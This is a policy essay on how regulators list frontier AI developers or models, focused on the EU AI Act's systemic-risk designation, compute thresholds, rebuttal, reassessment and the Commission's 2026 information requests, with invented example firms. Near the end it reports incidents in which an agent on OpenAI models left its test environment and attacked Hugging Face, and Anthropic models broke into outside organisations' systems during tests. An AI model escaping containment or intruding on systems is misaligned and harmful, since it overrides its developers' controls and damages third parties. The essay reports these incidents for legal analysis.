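# Designation Lists for Frontier AI Developers and Their Precedents in Finance and Digital Markets

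## What a designation list is and why frontier AI rules might need one

A designation list names the firms, services or products subject to a particular set of legal duties. A public authority draws up the list by deciding on each firm, service or product individually, and each decision to include one is called a designation. Regulators in several fields use such lists. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The European Commission names "gatekeepers", large digital companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach their users. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products.

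Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, are newer candidates for such a list. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts their number in the United States at five to ten. Even if the names seem obvious, lawmakers who write safety duties for frontier developers still have to decide whether those duties apply to a company just outside this group, or to a small one with a single unusually good model.

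The decision about whom to designate matters more if the duty is to stop. A triggered pause halts some AI development when one developer reports crossing a danger threshold, and it binds other developers too. It does so because a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, and the world would be no safer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. In 2026 it loosened the promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement about the same pressure. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination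 to pace automated research* summarises their complaint that every company has reason not to slow down alone and that no tools exist for a coordinated slowdown.

A triggered pause would remove that reason by stopping the rivals as well, but someone has to decide who counts as a rival. If the pause covers too few, an unlisted company gains ground on those that stop. If it covers too many, it also stops university groups and start-ups that could not build anything dangerous. The decision has to be made before the report comes in, because the rivals would keep training during any argument over who counts.

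Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, would have to obey a pause on AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable." He proposes a gentler measure, a law with speed limits for AI systems that build their successors. That law would bind frontier companies but not smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so, like a pause, it would need to define which companies it covers.

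### Three ways to draw the line

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, spent $1.1 billion on AI research and development last year by its widest count. That total includes $150 million for the computers that run its chat assistant, whose conversations Larkfield's engineers use to train the next model. A law for frontier developers might set its threshold at $1 billion, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute does. The statute would cover anyone who spent more than that on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Larkfield's spending last year exceeds the threshold only if the $150 million counts, since the total is $950 million without it.

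Lawmakers can let the definition apply by itself. Larkfield's lawyers then read it and form a view about the $150 million, and the company acts on that view without any official notice. The state spends nothing at the start, and the duties apply as soon as the company meets the definition. But if the lawyers settle on $950 million, the authorities may not find out until something goes wrong and a regulator sues, and the court may not rule until years after the conduct.

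Under registration, firms still judge for themselves whether they meet the legal definition, but they must also report it if they do. Larkfield makes the same judgement about the same $150 million, but failing to file is now a separate offence, and the authority has a list of every firm that filed. The register does not show why a firm is absent. Larkfield may be missing because it is below the threshold, because its lawyers made a mistake, or because it knew it had to file and chose not to.

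With designation, the authority makes the judgement. Its staff ask for Larkfield's accounts, send the company a provisional view, read its reply and issue a decision. The duties start on the date of that decision or soon after. The argument over the $150 million takes place before any duty applies, and anyone, including competitors, can look up the result. But designation takes time and staff. The authority first has to notice Larkfield, and the company has no duties until the authority decides.

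Suppose a competitor then reports a dangerous capability. Under the bare definition, Larkfield's own lawyers decide the next day whether Larkfield must stop, even though the company has a strong financial interest in one answer. With a register, the question is already settled for companies that have filed. With designation, it is settled for companies the authority has already designated, but not for those whose cases are still open.

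A pause could also work without naming any developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide system to prevent any training run above a critical amount of computing, whoever attempts it. Such a rule would cover even a company that no official had heard of. But it is a definition that applies by itself, with the enforcement system taking the role that lawyers have in Larkfield's case, and it is only as good as its measure of computing. That measure would be the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

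### Presumption and rebuttal

Most regimes mix these methods, usually through a presumption that firms can rebut. The law states its test in words, for instance that a company's work could cause severe harm on a large scale. A company's accounts don't show whether it meets such a test, so lawmakers attach a number to it. Under the presumption, a firm that reaches the number is treated as meeting the test unless it shows otherwise with arguments and evidence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation.

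One procedure can combine all three methods. Larkfield reports that it has passed $1 billion, as in registration. The authority then presumes that Larkfield meets the verbal test, Larkfield replies, and the authority decides, as in designation. In its reply, Larkfield might dispute the number by arguing that running a chat assistant is not research. Or it might accept the number but argue that it does not meet the verbal test, for example because it spends nearly all the money on weather forecasting and its models could not hurt anyone. Lawmakers may allow both replies or only one, and a firm that can dispute only the number has a much weaker right of rebuttal.

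A presumption also decides who loses when the evidence is thin. Justia's *National Association of Telecommunications Officers and Advisors v. FCC* (2017) summarises an American example from cable television. Local authorities could regulate basic cable prices only where cable companies faced no effective competition. For decades the Federal Communications Commission presumed that there was none. It then reversed the presumption, so a local authority that wanted to regulate prices had to prove the lack of competition. The statute had not changed, and the appeals court let the reversal stand. An AI authority that had to prove Larkfield dangerous would need access to Larkfield's models and people able to test them. Requiring Larkfield to prove itself harmless would put the burden on the party that holds the evidence. That is the better argument for a presumption here, though proving that a model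 cannot do something is hard for anyone.

### Company, service or model

Larkfield sells three models, offers the chat assistant, and has a fourth model that only its staff use. An authority could name any of these, or Larkfield itself.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that a threshold should fit the aim of the rule. In its examples, a rule meant to address cyberattacks would select models by testing how well they find software flaws, while a rule meant to address too much dependence on one product would count commercial users. Counting users points towards listing a service rather than a model. Larkfield's assistant would then stay on the list when engineers replaced the model underneath it, and the fourth model, which has no customers, would not be listed.

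Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a designation list should name companies rather than models. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and attach other software to them, so a rule that applies to each new model must define "new", and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a workable definition exists. A company can also create dangers that don't come from a model, for example by letting a foreign government steal a research secret or by failing to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A model's size no longer tracks its ability as it once seemed to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. In an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial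 Intelligence* (2025), Ball argues that models may soon keep learning after release, which would leave no finished model to put on a list.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the largest weakness in the case for designation. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models well behind the frontier, a list of big spenders will miss them, and they say they have no very good answer to that. They are more confident that the law could handle evasion. Larkfield might divide its research among four subsidiaries with $275 million each, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be easy to spot. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared frontier AI frameworks and found that they agree on most duties but diverge on what to govern. Mixed designs also exist, such as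 a law that covers every activity of any company that has trained at least one model above a stated size.

For a triggered pause the argument for naming companies seems to me stronger than it is for safety duties in general.

A pause is meant to stop the development of new models, most of which do not yet exist when the authority compiles its list. Officials could not have known to designate Larkfield's fourth model ahead of time unless developers had to report training runs before they began.

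Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if dangerous findings bring a developer under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for them. A triggered pause has the same problem, because the finding starts the halt. Making listed rivals pause too reduces the problem, because the company that reports does not fall behind them, but it still loses time. It also falls behind any developer the authority left off the list, so gaps in the list would make honest reports less likely.

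### How far the authority may depart from the number

Discretion is an authority's freedom to depart from the numerical criteria. The authority may be free to leave Larkfield off the list at $1.1 billion because Larkfield forecasts the weather. It may also be free to list a company that spends only $300 million but has built something alarming. A law can grant either freedom without the other.

Regulators may need discretion to designate firms below a numerical threshold because thresholds become outdated. Caputo (2025) describes how regulators could once follow AI progress by tracking the resources used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and cites growing evidence that this period is ending. A regulator bound by the previous year's threshold would have had to ignore o1-mini. But discretion also makes it hard for firms to plan, because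 they cannot predict the regulator's judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). This is a critic's description and concerns releases rather than lists, but it fairly illustrates what developers fear from discretion without published tests.

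A regulator can combine a presumption with a published set of factors, which gives it more discretion than a fixed threshold but less than an open-ended judgment. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this to designate areas with too much fine-particle pollution, starting from a presumption about metropolitan areas and then applying a nine-factor test. Counties and others sued, and the court largely upheld the agency, according to Syfert's summary of the case. The judges relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, so a US authority with an AI list would be in a stronger legal position if Congress wrote the presumption and the factors into the law.

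### Five questions for every list

The same five questions apply to any regime of this kind, in finance, digital markets or AI.

1. What does the authority name: a company, a service or a model?
2. On what criteria does it decide, and how much discretion does it have to depart from them?
3. Who must prove what? This covers the presumption, the kinds of rebuttal that the law allows, and the evidence that each side has to produce.
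4. How long does it take? There are several clocks here. One runs from the day a firm crosses the line to the day the authority knows, a second from there to the decision, and a third from the decision to the first duty. A measure based on last year's spending can lose a year on the first clock alone, which is presumably why Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute also counts planned spending. A lawsuit may stop the third clock or leave it running.
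5. How does a firm get off the list? Removal is de-designation. It may follow automatically when the number falls, or only after a periodic review, or only if the firm applies and proves its case.

A triggered pause complicates the fifth question. A company that obeys the pause stops training and so spends less. If the list is based on yearly spending and removal is automatic, Larkfield could drop below $1 billion because it complied, leave the list, and be free to resume training while the danger that caused the pause remained.

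## How the EU AI Act names models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act lists models with systemic risk, rather than the companies that develop them. A model is covered automatically if it meets the Act's definition, and the company must then notify the European Commission. The Commission can also designate models that the definition missed or that nobody reported. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, handles the cases.

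A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains providers' duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its hardware. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model has systemic risk.

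### What systemic risk means in the Act

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other firms build on the model.

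High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this standard is not a fixed level of ability and that the Commission expects it to rise. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when its competitors improve, even if it has not changed.

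Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, began to apply. The amendments did not change Articles 51 or 52.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides, in light of the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. Only the second condition requires a decision, so a model that meets the first has systemic risk in law from that moment, even if the Commission does not know about it.

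### Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to meet the first condition, high-impact capabilities, if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, estimated in its questions and answers that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the requirement, or of the day "it becomes known that it will be met" if that comes first. Because companies plan large training runs and reserve computers for them well in advance, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting for as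 long as it develops the model. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A company that modifies someone else's high-impact model may also have to notify the Commission if the modification is large enough.

The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before training begins, which is the early notice a triggered pause would need. But the duty is limited because the Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. It is less clear how far the Act covers a model that a company never releases.

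### Rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), a provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", the model presents no systemic risk although it meets the requirement. The word "exceptionally" means that the compute threshold normally settles the matter. The EU's Digital Markets Act has similar wording for gatekeepers. Article 52(3) obliges the Commission to reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, so the burden of proof is on the provider.

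The guidelines set the bar a little more exactly. A provider that attacks the presumption must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the idea that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks for the capabilities the model has reached or should reach, including benchmark results. Forecasts will do if training is unfinished, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a model's scores from its size and training. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on ability:

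- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model
- the kinds of input and output, the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once

A provider may instead concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. This is much harder to argue, because the Commission does not count existing or planned safety measures. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages it. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

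Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer with the chat assistant, plans a new model called Alder. On 1 March it reserves enough computers to train Alder with 3.0×10²⁵ FLOP. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission, although training will not start until April. Its engineers forecast that Alder will be good at office tasks but well behind the leading models in coding, mathematics and biology, and Larkfield sends those forecasts with the notification.

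The Commission would compare Alder with the most advanced models at the time of notification. It would also consider how well training computation indicates a model's rank at that time, and how far Alder exceeds the threshold. Alder's training computation is three times the threshold, which counts against Larkfield. This would matter much less if the leading models used a hundred times the threshold, and the forecasts might then be enough to persuade the Commission. Alder's refusal to answer questions about weapons would not help Larkfield's case.

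Before refusing, the Commission must send Larkfield a draft decision, let it reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the duties still apply during the wait. If Alder passes 10²⁵ FLOP in June and the Commission accepts the arguments in September, Larkfield must comply until it hears the result. If further training then sharply raises Alder's coding scores, Larkfield must notify the Commission again, and the Commission may reverse its decision.

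This example also shows a weakness in the presumption. The threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP while the standard it represents keeps rising. Each year more models should pass the threshold without coming near the frontier, and each of their providers could truthfully make Larkfield's argument. Rebuttals that the Act allows only "exceptionally" would then become routine, and the AI Office would spend its time on models that the Act was not meant to cover.

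Developers do not need to rebut the presumption of systemic risk for large models that are not general-purpose. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It makes exceptions for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, and it gives a weather model as an example of one that is out of scope.

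All this depends on guidelines that do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but they do describe how the Commission intends to enforce it. It is less certain whether the Commission has revised the guidelines. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives one publication date, 18 July 2025, and mentions no later version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. However, it describes the same 10²³ criterion as the 2025 guidelines, and its second date is exactly a year after the original. The 2026 dates therefore seem more likely to be mistakes than evidence of a revision, though the Commission could have revised the guidelines without changing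 the criterion.

### A model that nobody reported

Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks if it learns of the model and nobody has notified it. The Commission's guidelines interpret this power as applying to models that already meet the first condition and whose providers broke the duty to notify.

Quillon, another invented company, sells a model called Ardent. The main training run used 8×10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the 10²⁵ threshold. After release, Quillon's engineers spent a further 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP training Ardent to reason through longer problems. The company considered this an update and notified nobody. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the main run counts as part of the same model, so Ardent's total is 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

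The AI Office might hear about Ardent from a competitor or from outside researchers who estimate the size of training runs. It can then demand documents under Article 91 and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

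Once the Commission designates Ardent, Quillon's duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. Quillon has therefore been in breach for every month it failed to notify the Commission, and it may also be fined for that failure. Backdating the duties removes much of the incentive to stay silent, provided that the AI Office finds out. However, the model will still have been on sale for months while nobody had assessed its risks.

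Quillon's position on rebuttal is also weaker than Larkfield's. Article 52(2) allows a provider to present arguments "with its notification", and Quillon never sent one. The Act does not specify whether a provider that notifies late can still present arguments. Quillon would presumably still have the right to be heard before the Commission decides, since EU law gives this right to anyone facing an adverse individual decision.

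### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also list a model that is below the threshold. It acts on its own initiative (the Act's Latin phrase is *ex officio*) or after a warning from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which law firms reproduce in pages such as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. In the Act as adopted in 2024 there are seven:

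- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide text
- (c) the computation used in training, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy that training took
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, with the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and special types of data such as biological sequences
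- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of ability, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
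- (g) the number of registered end-users

The annex does not weight its criteria, and its only numerical threshold concerns business users. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya. One criterion may still dominate, since the European Commission writes in its answers to companies' questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". That would let the Commission designate a small but unusually capable model such as o1-mini.

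The panel's warning is called a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions of Article 51 (point (b)). The alert must give reasons, the relevant facts and a contact point at the provider. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so an alert needs at least 31 votes if every seat is filled. The Commission then informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and may investigate but is not required to act.

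Article 52(4) links designation under Annex XIII only to alerts that a model poses a concrete risk. If the scientific panel wanted a model listed because of its reach, it would have to point to such a risk as well. This limit matters less than it seems to, because the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative.

A third invented company, Brennick, makes a model called Tally that reads and writes business documents. Training took 6×10²⁴ FLOP, and 14,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Brennick has no duty to notify, and it has only the duties of an ordinary provider unless the Commission designates Tally. Tally meets the business-user presumption, but this is much narrower than the FLOP presumption because it settles only criterion (f) and leaves the other six open. The Commission would still have to show that Tally's capabilities or impact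 are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whereas Larkfield had to make its own case.

Brennick would have a serious legal argument that Tally cannot pose a systemic risk, however many customers it has. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and Tally, a competent office model, has none. The Commission would answer that Article 51 refers to capabilities *or* an impact, and that criteria (f) and (g) would be nearly pointless if only capabilities counted. Its questions and answers state that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. The Commission's reading fits the drafting better, but the Act's definition supports Brennick's, and only the Court of Justice could settle the point.

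A count of registered users could also miss businesses that rely on Tally. A business that uses Tally inside another company's accounting software may never have registered with Brennick. And if Brennick let anyone download the model without signing up, it might have no registered users, however many firms relied on the model.

### Reassessment

If the Commission designates Tally, Brennick's extra duties start on the day it receives the decision. Brennick may ask for a reassessment six months later at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision." It could report that its business users had dropped to 6,000, or that Tally had fallen far behind the most advanced models. To argue that the original designation was wrong, it would have to go to the EU courts, as with any Commission decision that has legal effects.

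The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses Tally and keeps it on the list, Brennick must wait at least another six months before asking again.

This route is open only to models designated under Article 52(4) and Annex XIII, so Alder and Ardent do not qualify. If the Commission rejected Larkfield's arguments, Alder would stay on the list with no written procedure for removing it, even if every competitor had overtaken it years later. Larkfield could argue that an outdated model no longer has high-impact capabilities and so no longer meets Article 51. But the presumption rests on cumulative computation, which never falls, and the guidelines tie the comparison with other models to the time of notification.

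Oddly, a company that reports its model on time has a worse route off the list than one whose model the Commission had to designate on its own initiative. The drafters may have assumed that the threshold would rise often enough for old models to fall below it.

### The published list

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and must keep it up to date. This duty is subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The Article does not specify what an entry must contain.

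The limit would matter most for models like Alder, which enter the system before training starts. Larkfield's competitors would learn from an entry in March that a large model was coming and roughly when, and Larkfield would call that a trade secret. The Commission could leave such a model off the public list until release while still holding Larkfield to its duties. If a pause were then triggered, the AI Office would know of training runs that the public list did not show, and developers that had stopped could not check for themselves that their rivals had stopped too.

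### Changing the numbers

The Commission can change both the threshold and the criteria by delegated act, which lets it amend or add to the non-essential parts of an EU law without going through the full legislative process. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block such an act. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware, and it may add benchmarks and other indicators. Under Article 52(4), it may specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

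The Commission could raise the training-compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations without a new law. The presumption would then no longer cover the next models from providers like Larkfield and Quillon, and the Commission would have to justify listing them under the Annex XIII criteria. Articles 51 and 52 contain no rule for models already on the list.

In July 2026 the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a report by the news service MLex, an internal Commission note from earlier in the year listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether setting an item aside meant dropping it for the year.

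The Commission has collected technical advice for such changes. Between September 2024 and June 2025 its science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of outside experts, whose work also informed the July 2025 guidelines. In October 2025 it presented six reports. One covers training-compute thresholds, and another proposes a way to identify the high-impact capabilities that the threshold stands in for. Two cover how to classify general-purpose models and when a modified model counts as a new one. A fifth covers safety benchmarks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), the sixth, bears directly on Tally's case because it addresses the part of Annex XIII that depends on how widely people use a model. The reports are external studies and do not bind the Commission.

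### What follows from naming models

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can define a "new" model well enough to regulate models one at a time. The Commission deals with this problem by defining a model very broadly. Under its guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. Larkfield could therefore update Alder every week for two years without a new notification, as long as Alder was already on the list. A new pre-training run would produce a new model, with its own compute estimate and two-week notification period.

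That rule is workable, but it relies on developers continuing to build models in large, separate training runs. Its application is also less clear for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. If a distilled model counts as part of a listed parent model, it is on the list too. If it counts as a new model, it may have needed very little computation, and the Commission would have to use Annex XIII to designate it.

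Although the list names models, the duties fall on their providers, and a provider has them only for the models named. Larkfield must assess the risks of Alder, but it has no equivalent duty for a smaller model it sells alongside Alder or for research its staff have not yet turned into a model. One model can also lead to duties for two companies, because a firm that modifies Alder heavily enough becomes a provider itself.

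To use the list for a triggered pause, regulators would need an extra step to get from models to companies. A rule could bind every company that provides a listed model. That rule would be easy to write, but it would miss a developer that had large computers and no model on the EU market yet, and it might cover Larkfield because of a model that all others had surpassed. Notifications of planned training would help identify the new developer, provided that it intended to sell in the EU.

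Under a spending test, a company could drop off the list because it obeyed a pause, and naming models avoids this problem. The EU's presumption is based on a model's cumulative computation, which cannot fall, so obeying a pause would never take a company off the list.

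## What the European Commission has done with its AI designation power

By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires. It also did not appear to have published the number of models that providers had notified, any decision designating a model, or any decision on a rebuttal. Some of this information could still be on an official page that few people have noticed.

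According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, so the AI Office has had sixteen months to receive notifications. The leading developers have almost certainly trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so an empty list would be hard to explain.

The Commission does not seem to have explained the delay in publishing its first list. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for it and lets the Commission protect trade secrets. The AI Office also had no enforcement powers until August 2026, so it may have wanted to check the notifications before publishing names that companies could challenge. Confidentiality is the weakest of these possible explanations, because the names of models already on sale are not secret.

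Because the Commission has published no decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether any provider has tried to rebut the presumption or what evidence the AI Office would accept. Courts also cannot settle open legal questions, such as whether a widely used office model like Brennick's Tally can have systemic risk, until the Commission issues a decision that a company can challenge.

### The information requests of August 2026

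The AI Office has been quicker to request information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives the same date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August, so Mondaq's date must be too late.

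Most news reports describe one batch of requests to more than 30 companies, covering both safety and copyright. Mondaq describes two sets. It reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release, and went to an unstated number of companies, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If Mondaq is right, the figure of more than 30 is not evidence of how many companies have a model with systemic risk.

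Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains their extra duties. To send those questions, the AI Office must have decided which companies to treat as such providers, so it has a working list of some kind, whether the names came from notifications or its own research. The listed companies presumably know they are on it, since they received the questions, but their customers and competitors do not.

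Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but would not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A week later the Commission would not even say which countries they were in, Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported, although a spokesman had told Borak that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

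It is a little unclear how binding the requests are. Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the AI Office sends a *simple* request about an AI system (the finished product, not the underlying model), the company need not reply but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. For general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents, and the request must include a deadline and a warning about fines. A provider would be rash to treat the title as permission not to reply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

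### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-July 2026 an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Financial Express reported on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. Commission officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

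Virkkunen followed up on 9 October by convening the Act's scientific panel and speaking to it about incidents at several developers and at organisations that evaluate models. She then confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

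Those topics are almost the same as those in the August safety set, so in October the Commission may partly have been naming two companies it had already questioned, although Punto Informatico presents the requests as new. Several outlets called the step an investigation, but requests for information come before a possible formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains, and the Commission does not seem to have announced one.

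Both companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to reduce risks and report serious incidents. Because the commitment is made by the company, a signature does not show which of its models the Commission counts as having systemic risk.

### Access to Mythos and Astra

Regulators can learn more from testing a model than from reading answers about it. In May 2026 the Commission had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to selected partners. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier could not say whether it would get access. OpenAI, however, had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*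 concluded that EU regulators depended on companies' goodwill, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

By June, Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. In September, Regnier told reporters that ENISA had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. He did not name the models, so it is unconfirmed whether ENISA can test Mythos 5, the later version of Anthropic's model, or GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September.

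Even full access for ENISA would do little to determine which models are designated. ENISA advises the Commission department that houses the AI Office, but it does not decide which models have systemic risk, and its expertise covers only one of the dangers the Act addresses. Its results could count as evidence of a model's abilities under Annex XIII. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself under Article 92. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen replied that companies would have to grant access "where necessary" from August. The Commission does not appear to have announced any use of that power.

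### Does the Act reach models still in testing?

The July incidents raised a question that the drafters had only partly answered: whether the rules cover a model that its developer never sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident." OpenAI had never offered that model to customers.

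The case against coverage starts with Article 2(8), which excludes the research, testing and development that a company does on a model before it has either placed the model on the market or put it into service. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that under Article 3(9) a company does so when it first makes a model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. On a plain reading, a research model that has only run inside OpenAI has not been placed on the market.

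A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a broader reading. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission can plausibly argue that Article 2(8) no longer protects the developer, because an agent attacking another company's servers is no longer just taking part in a test. But losing that exclusion does not bring the model within Article 2(1)(a), because OpenAI's failure to contain its model does not amount to making it available to Hugging Face. An effect on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which matters only once the Act applies to the model.

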